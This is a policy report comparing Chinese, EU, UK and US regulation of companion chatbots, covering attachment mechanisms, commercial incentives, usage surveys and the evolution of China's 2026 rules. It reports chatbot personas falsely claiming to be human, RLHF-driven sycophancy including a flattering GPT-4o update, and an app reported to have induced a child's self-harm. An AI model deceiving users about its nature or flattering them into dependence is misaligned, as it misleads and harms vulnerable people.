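# How Chinese and Western rules treat emotionally engaging chatbots

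## Companion chatbots and the laws that apply to them

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI program that people use, or that a company designs, for a continuing personal relationship, such as that of a friend, partner, relative or confidant. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples. General-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and ByteDance's Doubao, are assistants for many tasks, but some people also use them as companions. A law that covers only dedicated companion products does not apply to that use.

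China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and several US states now have rules that cover at least some of these chatbots, and most of the rules aimed specifically at companionship are less than two years old. They address different harms. The Chinese rules single out emotional dependence, meaning emotional reliance on a chatbot that the user finds hard to reduce or that crowds out other parts of life. EU law mainly addresses manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment, and the unfair treatment of consumers. The California and New York laws mainly address suicide and users who mistake the chatbot for a person. The UK's Online Safety Act covers illegal content and content harmful to children.

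### How a chatbot creates attachment

The language model behind a companion has no fixed character. The company, or often a user, writes a description of one, with a name, a history and a manner of speaking, and the software places that text before every conversation so that the replies stay in character. The persona can claim to be human even when a user asks directly. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, reproduces answers that chatbots gave in November 2026 to the question "Are you human?" One persona on Character.AI replied "Yes, I am", and an imitation of Oscar Wilde on the same service claimed to be "quite human". A persona on a smaller service, Nastia, admitted it was not human but said it felt "very much alive". A handful of screenshots cannot show how often this happens.

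Memory adds a sense of being known. A language model by itself does not retain anything between conversations, so the product stores past messages, or notes about the user, and gives the model the relevant ones when a new conversation starts. A companion can then ask, at any hour, how Tuesday's job interview went. In *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the Fudan University psychologist Wang Zhechen argues that children and older adults are more prone than others to attachment because the AI is always there, does not lose patience and goes along with whatever they want.

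That last trait comes largely from training. Developers first train a model to predict text and then tune it with a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two or more answers to the same message and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and the developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Nothing in this procedure separates an answer that people like because it is right from an answer that they like because it flatters them. If raters lean even slightly towards agreement, many rounds of adjustment will push the chatbot the same way. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user. (The Chinese rules speak of catering excessively to users.)

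In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, within days of release because the model had become too flattering. The company partly blamed a new training signal that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Users also contribute to the process. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026), a discussion paper for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, cites MIT researchers who describe a loop. People who believe, or hope, that a chatbot cares about them write to it in ways that draw out caring replies, and the replies reinforce the belief. Some users report feeling guilty when they cannot give their companion enough attention. Many started with work or study rather than looking for a companion, and gradually moved on to personal matters as they came to trust the system. This is one reason Goutbeek thinks regulators should focus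 more on how people use a product and less on what its maker intended.

Surveys alone cannot settle whether the product causes the attachment, since lonely people may use chatbots more. Goutbeek reports a randomised trial, which avoids this problem, with 3,532 participants. In it, a relationship-oriented AI increased emotional attachment. Participants assigned to more frequent use showed no measurable gain in well-being, yet they expressed a stronger desire to go on using the AI. People can therefore want more of a companion without being better off for it, and a company that measures only their desire to continue will not notice the lack of benefit.

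The psychological effects of companion chatbots depend on how they are designed. Goutbeek points to a longitudinal study in which the effects varied with emotional tone, voice and the degree of personalisation, and argues that developers could build chatbots that agree less, make clear that they are not human and encourage people to seek human company. Attachment to a chatbot is also not harmful in itself. The legal paper *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* uses the term "emulated empathy" for chatbots that invite self-disclosure and act as if they care, and acknowledges that this can support a user's autonomy as well as undermine it.

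### What a company gains from attachment

The most obvious gain is the time users spend. According to Goutbeek, the average Character.AI user spends 93 minutes a day on the service, nearly eight times the length of the average ChatGPT session. This comparison overstates the gap because it sets a full day's use against a single session, but 93 minutes a day is still a large amount of time.

The company pays for the computing power behind every reply, so under a flat monthly subscription, a user who talks all evening costs it more than one who looks in briefly. A subscription business benefits from users' attachment when it leads them to renew. With advertising, longer conversations can also bring in revenue, because each message is another chance to show an ad. For that reason, Goutbeek treats OpenAI's January 2026 announcement that it would bring advertising to the free tier of ChatGPT, which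 more than 100 million Europeans use, as a turning point. Advertisers pay for attention and precise targeting, and companionship provides both. Goutbeek cites research in which empathetic replies made users more willing to share personal information.

OpenAI has promised to label advertisements clearly and keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers. Goutbeek doubts that such promises last, and recalls that Facebook once promised its users strong control over their data. Goutbeek drew this analogy with social media three months after OpenAI's announcement, before there was any record of how advertising affects a chatbot's design. The argument is best read as a forecast with a plausible mechanism.

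The remaining incentive is lock-in. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there. A chatbot has no such network, but a bond with one particular system keeps users in the same way. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in 2025, users who had grown attached to the old one protested, and the company brought it back within days. Replika also reversed course after it removed erotic roleplay and users described something like bereavement. The effect of this attachment has limits, since OpenAI still retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Regulators also need to consider it, because a rule that forces a company to switch off a companion overnight may cause the same distress.

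*Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* proposes the term "intimacy capitalism" for the way firms shape people's relationships with companion chatbots and earn money from them.

### How common companion use is

Estimates range from under 10% to about 40% of young people, and much of the difference comes from how the question is worded.

Ofcom, the UK's communications and online safety regulator, surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026 and found that 81% of the children had used a chatbot in the previous six months (*Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, 2026). Accounts differ on which age group this figure covers. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives it for ages 11 to 17, whereas Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) gives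 it for internet users aged 8 to 17.

Among the children who used chatbots, 53% did so for schoolwork or homework and 9% for company or someone to talk to. If that 9% and the overall share of children using chatbots both cover ages 8 to 17, about 7% of British children online have turned to a chatbot for company. The Bangladeshi outlet bdnews24 (2026), in a Bengali article on the same research, reports that just over a third of 13-to-17-year-olds had done some role-play with a chatbot, which included asking it to act like a person. Role-play uses the same features as a relationship with a chatbot, but trying it doesn't mean a child has such a relationship.

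For *Talking to machines*, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026. It found that 78% had used an AI assistant and 8% an AI companion. The 8% is close to Ofcom's lower figure, but eSafety asked about the type of product instead of the purpose, so it leaves out children who confide only in an ordinary assistant.

American figures look more dramatic. Goutbeek quotes a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, in which 42% of high school students said that they or a friend had used AI as a friend, and 19% as a romantic partner. Because the question included friends, one student with an AI girlfriend can lead a dozen classmates to answer yes. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) is based on a nationally representative sample of 1,211 Americans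 aged 9 to 17. It combines chatbots and companions in one question, so it cannot isolate companion use, but its other results do not fit well with mass dependence. About 47% of teenagers used AI at least weekly in their free time, but only 11% of teenage users enjoyed it "a lot", and 4% of the young people named ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without.

In China, the China Youth and Children Research Center surveyed more than 8,500 minors in 2025. Xinhua reports that over 60% had used AI, and that more than 20% wanted to chat only with AI and "did not want to talk with real people". Xinhua does not say whether the 20% is a share of all the minors or only of those who had used AI. If it is only of AI users, it would be roughly one in eight of the whole sample. The Chinese figure measures a strong preference, while Ofcom's 9% measures a reason for use, so the two can't be used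 to compare how attached Chinese and British children are to chatbots.

### The laws in December 2026

China has the most specific national rules. Its Interim Measures for anthropomorphic AI interactive services (the Chinese companion rules) date from 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead regulator of online services and AI, drew them up with four other government bodies. They apply to services that offer sustained emotional interaction. Among other things, they require providers to limit excessive use and to step in when a user is in crisis.

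The European Union has no law specifically on companion chatbots, but three sets of general rules can apply to them, and a fourth is in preparation. Article 5 of the AI Act of 2024 has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025, and since August 2026 the act has also required providers to let people know when they are dealing with an AI. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, governs online platforms and search engines, so whether it applies to a chatbot depends on whether the chatbot counts as one. Consumer law, especially the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, prohibits misleading or aggressive treatment of customers in any trade. Goutbeek thinks all of these contain the right principles but expects them to be hard to enforce, because the harm occurs in private conversations and affects some users more than others.

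The planned Digital Fairness Act could fill part of the gap. According to the European Parliament's tracking page, *Digital Fairness Act*, the European Commission scheduled its proposal for the fourth quarter of 2026. Its targets include addictive design and the exploitation of consumers' vulnerabilities. In the public consultation, which closed in October 2025, consumer organisations called for tighter rules, while platforms such as TikTok saw little need for them. Goutbeek wants the act to restrict advertising on AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes. After the Commission makes its proposal, Parliament and the member states' governments must still agree on a text.

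In the United States, the first companion chatbot laws have come from the states. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026. Both require companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to notify users that the companion is not human. California's law also gives injured people a private right of action, which lets them sue the company directly. Washington and Oregon passed their own companion chatbot laws in 2026, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

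At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for effects on children. The best known of several bills in Congress is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. Bills lapse if they have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The same order called for a federal law to override such laws, except those on child safety.

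The UK is extending the Online Safety Act 2023, which Parliament wrote with social media and search engines in mind, to more chatbots. The Act already covers some, such as those that search the internet or let users share content, but not standalone chatbots that do neither. Ofcom, the regulator, points out that it can use only the powers Parliament has given it. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, allows ministers to close this gap. On 8 December they opened a consultation on how to do so. It runs until 26 January 2027, and regulations are to follow later that year, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) adds that the proposals include a new category of AI services under Ofcom's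 supervision. The consultation concerns illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and encouragement of suicide, so a chatbot would not break these rules merely by making users dependent on it.

A separate set of British measures addresses companionship more directly, but only for children. The power to make them comes from section 214A of the Online Safety Act, which Parliament added in April 2026, according to Orrick's *The UK's Under-16 Social Media Ban* (2026). In June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026) announced a minimum age of 18 for "romantic companion" chatbots and limits on similar features in other chatbots. Reports in July disagreed about whether ministers had also decided to require breaks for under-18s. MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18*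 (2026) reported that they had, while Lewis Silkin (2026) described the idea as still under consideration. A later government fact sheet, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *New rules to protect children online* (2026), includes a question on how the breaks "will" work, which supports MLex's report. In it, the government promises the first regulations before the end of 2026 and changes in practice from spring 2027.

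"Western" covers three different systems. The EU applies broad rules on AI, platforms and consumers across 27 countries. The US has state statutes on companion chatbots but no comparable federal statute, and it relies heavily on lawsuits. The UK has a law about content that one regulator enforces and ministers can widen by regulation. In one respect the usual division between China and the West does not hold, because California and New York, like China, have laws specifically for companion chatbots, and the EU does not.

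| System | Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Regulator or enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Chinese companion rules | In force since 15 July 2026 | CAC, with other government bodies |
| EU | AI Act | In force; Article 5 bans apply since February 2025 | National authorities; European Commission for general-purpose models |
| EU | Digital Services Act | Applies in full since February 2024 | European Commission for the largest services; national authorities for the rest |
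| EU | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | National consumer authorities and courts |
| EU | Digital Fairness Act | Not law; Commission proposal due in the fourth quarter of 2026 | None yet |
| US, California | SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Courts, through private lawsuits |
| US, New York | AI companion law | In force since 5 November 2025 | State attorney general |
| US, Washington and Oregon | Companion chatbot laws of 2026 | Take effect on 1 January 2027 | Courts, through private lawsuits; also the attorney general in Washington |
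| US, federal | FTC Act | In force; FTC inquiry into companion chatbots since September 2025 | FTC |
| US, federal | GUARD Act | Bill of October 2025; lapses on 3 January 2027 unless passed | None yet |
| UK | Online Safety Act | In force for some chatbots; consultation on the rest closes on 26 January 2027 | Ofcom |
| UK | Children's regulations under section 214A | First set due before Parliament by the end of 2026, with effect from spring 2027 | Ofcom |

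## How China's rules moved from recommendation feeds to companions

China's rules on companion chatbots reuse measures that regulators first wrote for video games, recommendation feeds and generative AI. Each earlier set of rules dealt with a different way a product can keep people using it.

### The limits on minors' gaming

In 2019 the National Press and Publication Administration, which licenses games in China, limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online play on an ordinary day and three hours on a public holiday. It also barred them from playing at night and capped their monthly spending. In August 2021 it cut the allowance to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. Players register with their real name and identity number, the company checks these against a state database, and the game shuts children out when the hour ends.

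*China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes these limits as part of a wider effort against internet addiction. Children may not use their phones during school, and mobile internet providers must offer a minor mode, a restricted version of a service that parents can turn on. Singer and Sheehan, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, regard the companion rules as China's first use of these tools on AI.

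It is doubtful how well the original limits on children's gaming worked. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle et al., 2023) analysed about seven billion hours of play from before and after the 2019 limits and found no credible sign that heavy gaming had declined. The data did not separate children from adults, so the study could have missed a drop among children. It also did not cover the much stricter limit of 2021. Children can evade either limit by logging in with a grandparent's identity number.

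For companions, the regulators kept the age check, the minor mode and the option of capping a child's spending, but they did not set a fixed daily time limit. Parents can limit a child's time, and all users get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Hours are a poor measure of dependence on a companion, because someone who talks to one for twenty minutes every night, and to nobody else, would stay within any time limit written for games.

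### From feeds to generative AI

The provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022, shifted attention from how long people use a product to how it is designed. They apply to the software that chooses what people see next in news feeds, short-video apps, search results and online shops. Article 8 prohibits algorithms that lead users of any age into addiction or excessive spending. Article 18 prohibits providers from using recommendations to draw minors into internet addiction. Article 19 requires providers to consider older people's needs and protect them from fraud.

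*A Panoramic Analysis of China's AI Regulations* (Xie Shipo, Ren Zhengqi and Zhou Langxi, 2026) lists further duties under the same provisions. Users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations, and companies may not charge people unreasonably different prices based on their habits. Services that can sway public opinion must file their algorithms with the regulator, and the companion rules rely on the same filing system.

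The deep synthesis rules of January 2023 added a requirement to label face swaps, synthetic voices and similar material that people could mistake for real.

China's first rule on chatbot dependence took effect in August 2023. Article 10 of the measures on generative AI, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires providers to "prevent minor users from overreliance or addiction". The April 2023 draft had covered users of all ages and included fines, but the CAC limited the final duty to minors and removed the fines. PwC (2023), the accounting and consulting firm, interpreted the removal of the fines as a preference for correcting companies before punishing them. According to Singer and Sheehan, regulators neither added detail to the addiction clause nor enforced it. Adults were covered only by the general ban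 of 2022, which formally extends to algorithms that generate content but contains nothing specific to conversation.

In September 2025, TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, added dependence on AI companions to an official list of AI risks. The list is in version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance, not law. Singer and Sheehan quote the framework's reference to "addiction and dependence on anthropomorphic interaction AI products" and link it to events in the United States. Chinese policy discussions often cite the case of a Florida teenager who died by suicide after becoming attached to a Character.AI persona.

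Singer and Sheehan knew of no Chinese case with comparable publicity, but there was at least one similar report. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services and Its Achievement*, cite Chinese media coverage from June 2025 reporting that the chat app Zhumengdao had induced a ten-year-old girl to cut her wrist.

### The draft of December 2025 and the final text

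The CAC published a draft of the companion rules on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. In April 2026 it issued the final text jointly with the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) stresses that they supplement the 2022 and 2023 rules rather than replace them.

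Huanqiu (2025), the website of the newspaper *Global Times*, published the full draft, and the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa (2026) has translated the final text into Japanese. The two versions differ in scope, penalties and several duties.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Any service that simulates a human personality and interacts emotionally with people | Only sustained emotional interaction; customer service, question answering, work, study and research tools fall outside if they do not involve it |
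| User who announces suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation; provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | Provider intervenes, for example by offering help, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Training models on chats | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent only for interaction data that is sensitive personal information |
| Elderly users | No imitation of their relatives or of certain other people in their lives | No such ban; guidance and risk warnings instead |
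| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual relatives, partners or similar relationships; under-14s need a guardian's consent for other companion services |
| Flattery | No mention | No excessive catering that induces dependence and damages real relationships |
| Message after two hours | Take a break | Keep an eye on the time |
| Fines under the rules themselves | None | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

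The draft's definition immediately drew criticism, because almost any chatbot will interact emotionally with a user who mentions a feeling. In January, Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, wrote that "emotional interaction" might need further clarification. In *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, Geopolitechs asked whether the term covered ordinary text chatbots, or tutors for spoken languages. Singer and Sheehan doubted that the CAC would impose such heavy duties on every chatbot in the country, since that would hurt China's position in AI.

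The final text added the word "sustained" and the list of exclusions. These changes address the objection, but they don't prove that the CAC acted on any particular comment. In *The Regulation and Compliance Boundaries of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction*, Duan Zhichao, Wang Yuting and colleagues (2026) treat "sustained" as the decisive element because it separates long-term companionship from a single exchange with a customer service bot. Dong and Wang still find "emotional interaction" too abstract to give companies clear guidance.

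The human takeover was the draft's most unusual demand, and Singer and Sheehan called it striking and logistically complicated. A service with millions of users would need trained staff throughout the night. Singer and Sheehan also report that Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, objected that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse. Either problem could explain why the final text dropped the takeover, but the public arguments do not show which one mattered. Daum's worry still partly applies to the final text, because a phone call to a parent or spouse also breaks the conversation's privacy.

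That call can now concern more people. The draft required only minors and elderly users to name a guardian or emergency contact when they registered, while Article 12 of the final text requires providers to collect such details from users in general. But the final text drops the draft's separate duty to assess users' emotions and how dependent they had become. Providers must still be able to warn of excessive dependence and must act when they discover it, though those that look less carefully will discover less of it.

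The link between the objections and the outcome is easier to see for training data. Chinese companies normally train their models on users' conversations unless users opt out, as a national standard on generative AI allows. The draft would have required separate consent instead. Geopolitechs warned that this requirement would make the data almost impossible to obtain, and that real conversations are among the most valuable material for improving a model. In February, Singer and Sheehan called the clause "a prime candidate for being softened or removed entirely", and the CAC softened it in April.

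The narrower clause may still affect much of what people tell a companion. Under Chinese privacy law, sensitive personal information includes information about health, religious beliefs and finances, and everything about children under 14. A company that wants to train on intimate chats must therefore filter out such passages or ask for consent after all. Duan and colleagues advise companies that they may need to change the usual opt-out.

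Neither Geopolitechs nor Singer and Sheehan had objected to the ban on imitating an elderly user's relatives, so its removal is harder to explain. Two explanations are possible, but both are guesswork. The reason may have been commercial, since the state wants a market in companionship for the elderly, and an AI that talks like an absent son or a late wife is an obvious product for older people who live alone. Or the ban may have been dropped because it overlapped with separate measures on digital humans (AI characters with a visible human form), which the CAC had proposed earlier in April 2026. According to Duan and colleagues, those measures deal with permission to use a person's face or voice and with the interests of the dead.

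The CAC became stricter about minors between the draft and the final text. Under the draft, a 15-year-old could have had an AI girlfriend with a parent's consent. Article 14 of the final text forbids this even with consent, and it also forbids virtual relatives for minors. The final text is looser than the draft on other companion services, because teenagers aged 14 and over no longer need a guardian's consent to use them.

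Geopolitechs had criticized the draft from a teenager's point of view. It described a 16-year-old who has confided in a virtual companion for years, until a parent decides this is an addiction and emails the platform to have the whole chat history deleted. The final text addresses that criticism by dropping the guardian's right to demand deletion. But it also bans virtual partners, which conflicts with Geopolitechs' argument because it takes away both the relationship and the teenager's choice. None of these commentators had asked for such a ban.

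The clause on excessive catering is also new. The draft prohibited false promises, "emotional traps" and services that harm social relationships, but an AI that agreed with everything a user said would not clearly have broken it. Public comment in China does not always weaken a rule. In 2023 the CAC deleted the fines after the consultation, but this time it made the penalties heavier, while regulating fewer products and reducing companies' duties on data.

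### Why the state also promotes companions

Article 6 of the final text encourages companies to expand the use of human-like AI in cultural communication, childcare, companionship for the elderly and support for particular groups. The more cautious draft mentioned culture and the elderly but not childcare, and it encouraged new uses only where the provider had fully demonstrated that they were safe and reliable. The final text drops that condition. It also promises state support for domestic innovation in algorithms, software frameworks and chips.

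Article 3, on general principles, changed in the same direction. Dong and Wang point out that the final text added a commitment to give development and security equal weight. It also dropped the draft's aim of preventing "abuse and loss of control". These changes may partly reflect who wrote each version. The CAC wrote the draft alone, while the bodies that issued the final text include the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whose responsibilities include industrial growth. This is an inference from the signatories, as there is no published record of what each body asked for.

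Official support for emotional AI came before concern about it. Dong and Wang trace that support to the 2017 national AI plan, which called for assistants with "emotional interaction functions". In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" policy for spreading AI through the economy, which called for faster development of companion applications, among other products. The draft rules followed four months later. Li Qiangzhi, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, explained both the policy and the rules in an official commentary quoted by Geopolitechs. Li said that companion AI can help build a "warmer" society, and that the rules are meant to keep it from causing dependence, withdrawal from other people, or suicide.

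CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's English-language channel, reports that a CAC official took a similar position, acknowledging both the benefits of such services in education and elderly care and the concern about users' mental well-being. The regulators do not treat attachment to an AI as wrong in itself. Article 10 prohibits providers from aiming to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. A provider can offer a chatbot that keeps a widower company between his daughter's visits without having any of these aims.

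Chen Liang, a law dean at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told the *Economic Information Daily* (2026) that the rules will push companies away from maximum immersion and user loyalty, and towards healthy products with limits. That would require companies to give up some of the attachment that leads users to renew their subscriptions.

Of the uses listed in Article 6, childcare is the hardest to reconcile with Article 14, which forbids virtual relatives. The state wants products like a talking toy that tells bedtime stories, provided the parents of a child under 14 agree. But if the toy calls itself the child's big sister, it becomes a virtual relative. Small children give toys names and family roles without prompting from the manufacturer, so companies will have some trouble complying.

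### How technical standards fill in the rules

Chinese AI regulations are written in general terms, and much of their practical content comes later, in technical standards. The AI standards come mainly from TC260 (the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity), which works under the CAC. Singer and Sheehan describe how this worked for generative AI. The 2023 measures set broad demands on what models may produce, including loyalty to "core socialist values", but gave companies no way to test for them. Some months later, TC260 published a test in which the provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a prepared bank and the model must answer at least 90% of them acceptably.

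The regulation and the standard on labelling AI-generated content both took effect on 1 September 2025. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, wrote that this moved Chinese governance of generative AI from principles to "refined regulation".

The companion rules did not repeat this. TC260 had called for proposals for a matching standard by February 2026, but when the rules took effect in July, Zhang told *Southern Metropolis Daily* (2026) that it was still unclear when a provider must intervene. No quantified measure existed for when an AI induces addiction or when a user's distress calls for human help. A platform may break the law if it waits, but will annoy or frighten its users if it intervenes too readily. In the *Economic Information Daily*'s report, Fan Kefeng, vice president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, named supporting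 standards as one of the next tasks.

In August, Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, made the same request in *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026), asking for the principles to be turned into product requirements that an auditor can check. On 26 November, Ma Yufei (2026) was still asking in *Legal Daily* how standards could turn the rules on catering to users and on emergencies into testable parameters, so it seems that no companion standard was in force by then.

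TC260 has also produced two related documents, neither specific to companions. In January 2026 it published a draft guide to the security of AI applications in general. In April it consulted on ethical guidelines, which, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on Ethical Security Guidelines*, include the weakening of human control among five categories of risk. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi, Ant Group, Kuaishou and Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, helped draft the January guide (TC260, 2026), alongside state banks, ministries' data centres and research institutes. The companies know what is technically possible, but they would also gain from lenient thresholds.

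Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and TC260 member, has suggested how a standard might recognise emotional interaction. As Singer and Sheehan summarise the proposal, a dialogue qualifies if it meets at least two of three conditions: the system is actively recognising the user's emotions, the result affects its output, and it replies in a "structured empathetic style". This would work well for a product with a separate emotion detector, because an engineer can check whether the detector is running and where its results go. A language model needs no such component. It processes sadness in a message the same way it processes everything else, so a strict reader could find the first two conditions met in any sympathetic reply. The proposal also predates the final text and applies to a dialogue, whereas the law now depends on whether the interaction is sustained.

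Ma sees this as the central difficulty. A companion's persona, memory and emotional replies influence the user over many conversations, even though each message may be lawful and even kind. The test for generative AI works because a person can judge whether a single answer is acceptable. Testing for excessive catering would require following a relationship over weeks and deciding how much agreement is too much.

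It is also unclear which company should take such a test. Ma notes that one firm may supply the basic model, another fine-tune it, a third run the service and a fourth sell the device people use it on. The draft defined a provider as any organisation or individual that uses AI to provide these services. Dong and Wang found that definition vague, but the final text deletes it without settling whether a company that only supplies the model counts as a provider. Dong and Wang propose putting the main duties on whoever deals with the user, and holding the model's supplier responsible for what happens in the app only if it knew, or should have known, how its customer was using the model.

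## Which chatbots each law covers

Whether China's rules cover a chatbot depends on the kind of interaction the service provides. California's law depends on what the chatbot is capable of, and New York's mostly on what the company designed it to do, so the same chatbot can count as a companion in California and as an office tool in New York. The UK's Online Safety Act covers chatbots based on technical functions, such as web search, that have little to do with companionship. EU law does not define a companion chatbot.

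### China: sustained emotional interaction

Article 2 of the Chinese companion rules covers services that use AI to simulate a natural person's personality traits, ways of thinking and style of communication, and that provide sustained emotional interaction to the public in China. Duan and colleagues divide this definition into simulated personality, emotional interaction and continuity. In City-Yuwa's translation of the article, emotional interaction includes care, companionship and support by text, images, audio or video, so a companion can qualify without a face or a voice. Duan and colleagues think plain text or voice can lead to more attachment than a visible character, because it leaves more to the user's imagination.

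The simulated personality criterion excludes few chatbots. Singer and Sheehan observed that the draft's nearly identical wording could describe almost every public chatbot. Whether a chatbot is covered therefore depends mostly on the words "sustained" and "emotional".

The exclusions for customer service, question answering, work, education and research cover only services without sustained emotional interaction. A language tutor that only drills verbs is outside the rules, but one that also remembers that the learner is lonely and consoles her every evening is not exempt just because it is listed as an education app. The exclusions are strictly redundant, since a service without sustained emotional interaction never met the definition, but they help companies and local regulators identify which products to presume harmless.

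Latham & Watkins conclude that the rules probably do not cover services for a company's internal use, because the company does not offer them to the public. They also think the rules are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad, although the 2023 measures on generative AI expressly cover such providers.

General-purpose chatbots are hard to classify. Most people ask Doubao for facts or help with a task, but some confide in it, and Article 2 does not settle whether that makes the whole service a companion. Article 22 requires a security assessment when a provider launches a companion service or adds companion functions, which suggests that the rules can apply to one part of a larger product.

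The companies seem to have read them that way. According to Quartz (2026), Doubao told users that it would remove its tool for creating custom personas when the rules took effect, and Alibaba's chatbot Qwen gave a similar notice. The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China's new rules bite* (2026) reports that Tencent had withdrawn a comparable feature from its chatbot Yuanbao in June. That the companies kept the chatbots themselves is good evidence of where large companies think the danger lies, but their reading does not bind the CAC, which could still decide that an ordinary assistant with a long memory provides sustained emotional interaction.

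Dong and Wang want more detailed rules and suggest looking for four signs: the interaction continues over many rounds, the system adapts to the particular user, its emotional replies go beyond the task at hand, and its main purpose is something like a human relationship rather than a practical result. A service would not need to show all four. They also propose a new Article 2, limited to services whose main function or feature is to build, maintain or strengthen a lasting emotional relationship. The article would list typical cases, including AI pets, virtual idols that bond with their fans, non-medical emotional counselling, and simulated relatives, teachers or colleagues.

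This would give companies more certainty. But a chatbot whose main function is office work would fall outside the rules even if thousands of its users depended on it emotionally, unless a regulator could show that the relationship had become one of its main features. Though vague, the present wording leaves the CAC free to act in such a case.

### Hong Yanqing's test

Hong's test would apply to each dialogue separately. A dialogue would be covered if it met at least two of three conditions: the chatbot actively recognizes emotion, that recognition affects the output, and the reply is empathetic in style.

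The test is narrower than it first appears because its conditions are not independent. The results of emotion recognition cannot affect the output unless emotion recognition is active, so any dialogue that meets the second condition also meets the first and qualifies. Without emotion recognition, an empathetic style is not enough. In effect, a dialogue qualifies if the system recognises emotions and either uses the results or replies empathetically.

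The test could therefore miss real companion chatbots. Suppose an app offers a virtual girlfriend who messages every user at eleven each night and answers everything in the same adoring tone. If "recognition" means a separate component that classifies the user's mood, this app has none and isn't covered, however attached its users become. A company could deliberately leave the component out to avoid the rules. A regulator could cover such apps only by reading "recognition" so broadly that almost any sympathetic reply qualifies.

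The test could also cover the wrong products. A customer service bot that detects an angry caller and switches to an apologetic script meets at least two of its conditions, although the final rules exclude ordinary customer service. The developer of a homework tool might add a detector for suicidal messages so that the tool responds with a helpline number. Because the tool would be recognising an emotion and changing its output, the conversation would count as a regulated emotional interaction under the test, which gives the developer a reason not to add the detector.

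Singer and Sheehan mention that Hong's piece discusses potential pitfalls, so Hong may have anticipated some of these problems. One remedy would be to disregard emotion recognition used only to detect a crisis, and to apply the test to several weeks of a user's conversations.

### California and New York: capability and design

California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". This includes showing anthropomorphic features and being able to sustain a relationship over multiple interactions, according to the enacted text in LegiScan's *CA SB243*. New York's law, Article 47 of the state's General Business Law, covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship and lists the ways they do so.

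| | California, SB 243 | New York, Article 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the definition | What the chatbot is capable of | What the system's design is meant to simulate |
| Traits | Adaptive, human-like responses; ability to meet social needs, including through anthropomorphic features and a relationship across interactions | Remembers earlier sessions and preferences; asks emotional questions unprompted; keeps up a dialogue about personal matters |
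| Excluded business tools | Bots used only for customer service, business operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance | Systems that a business uses solely for customer service or internal purposes; systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance |
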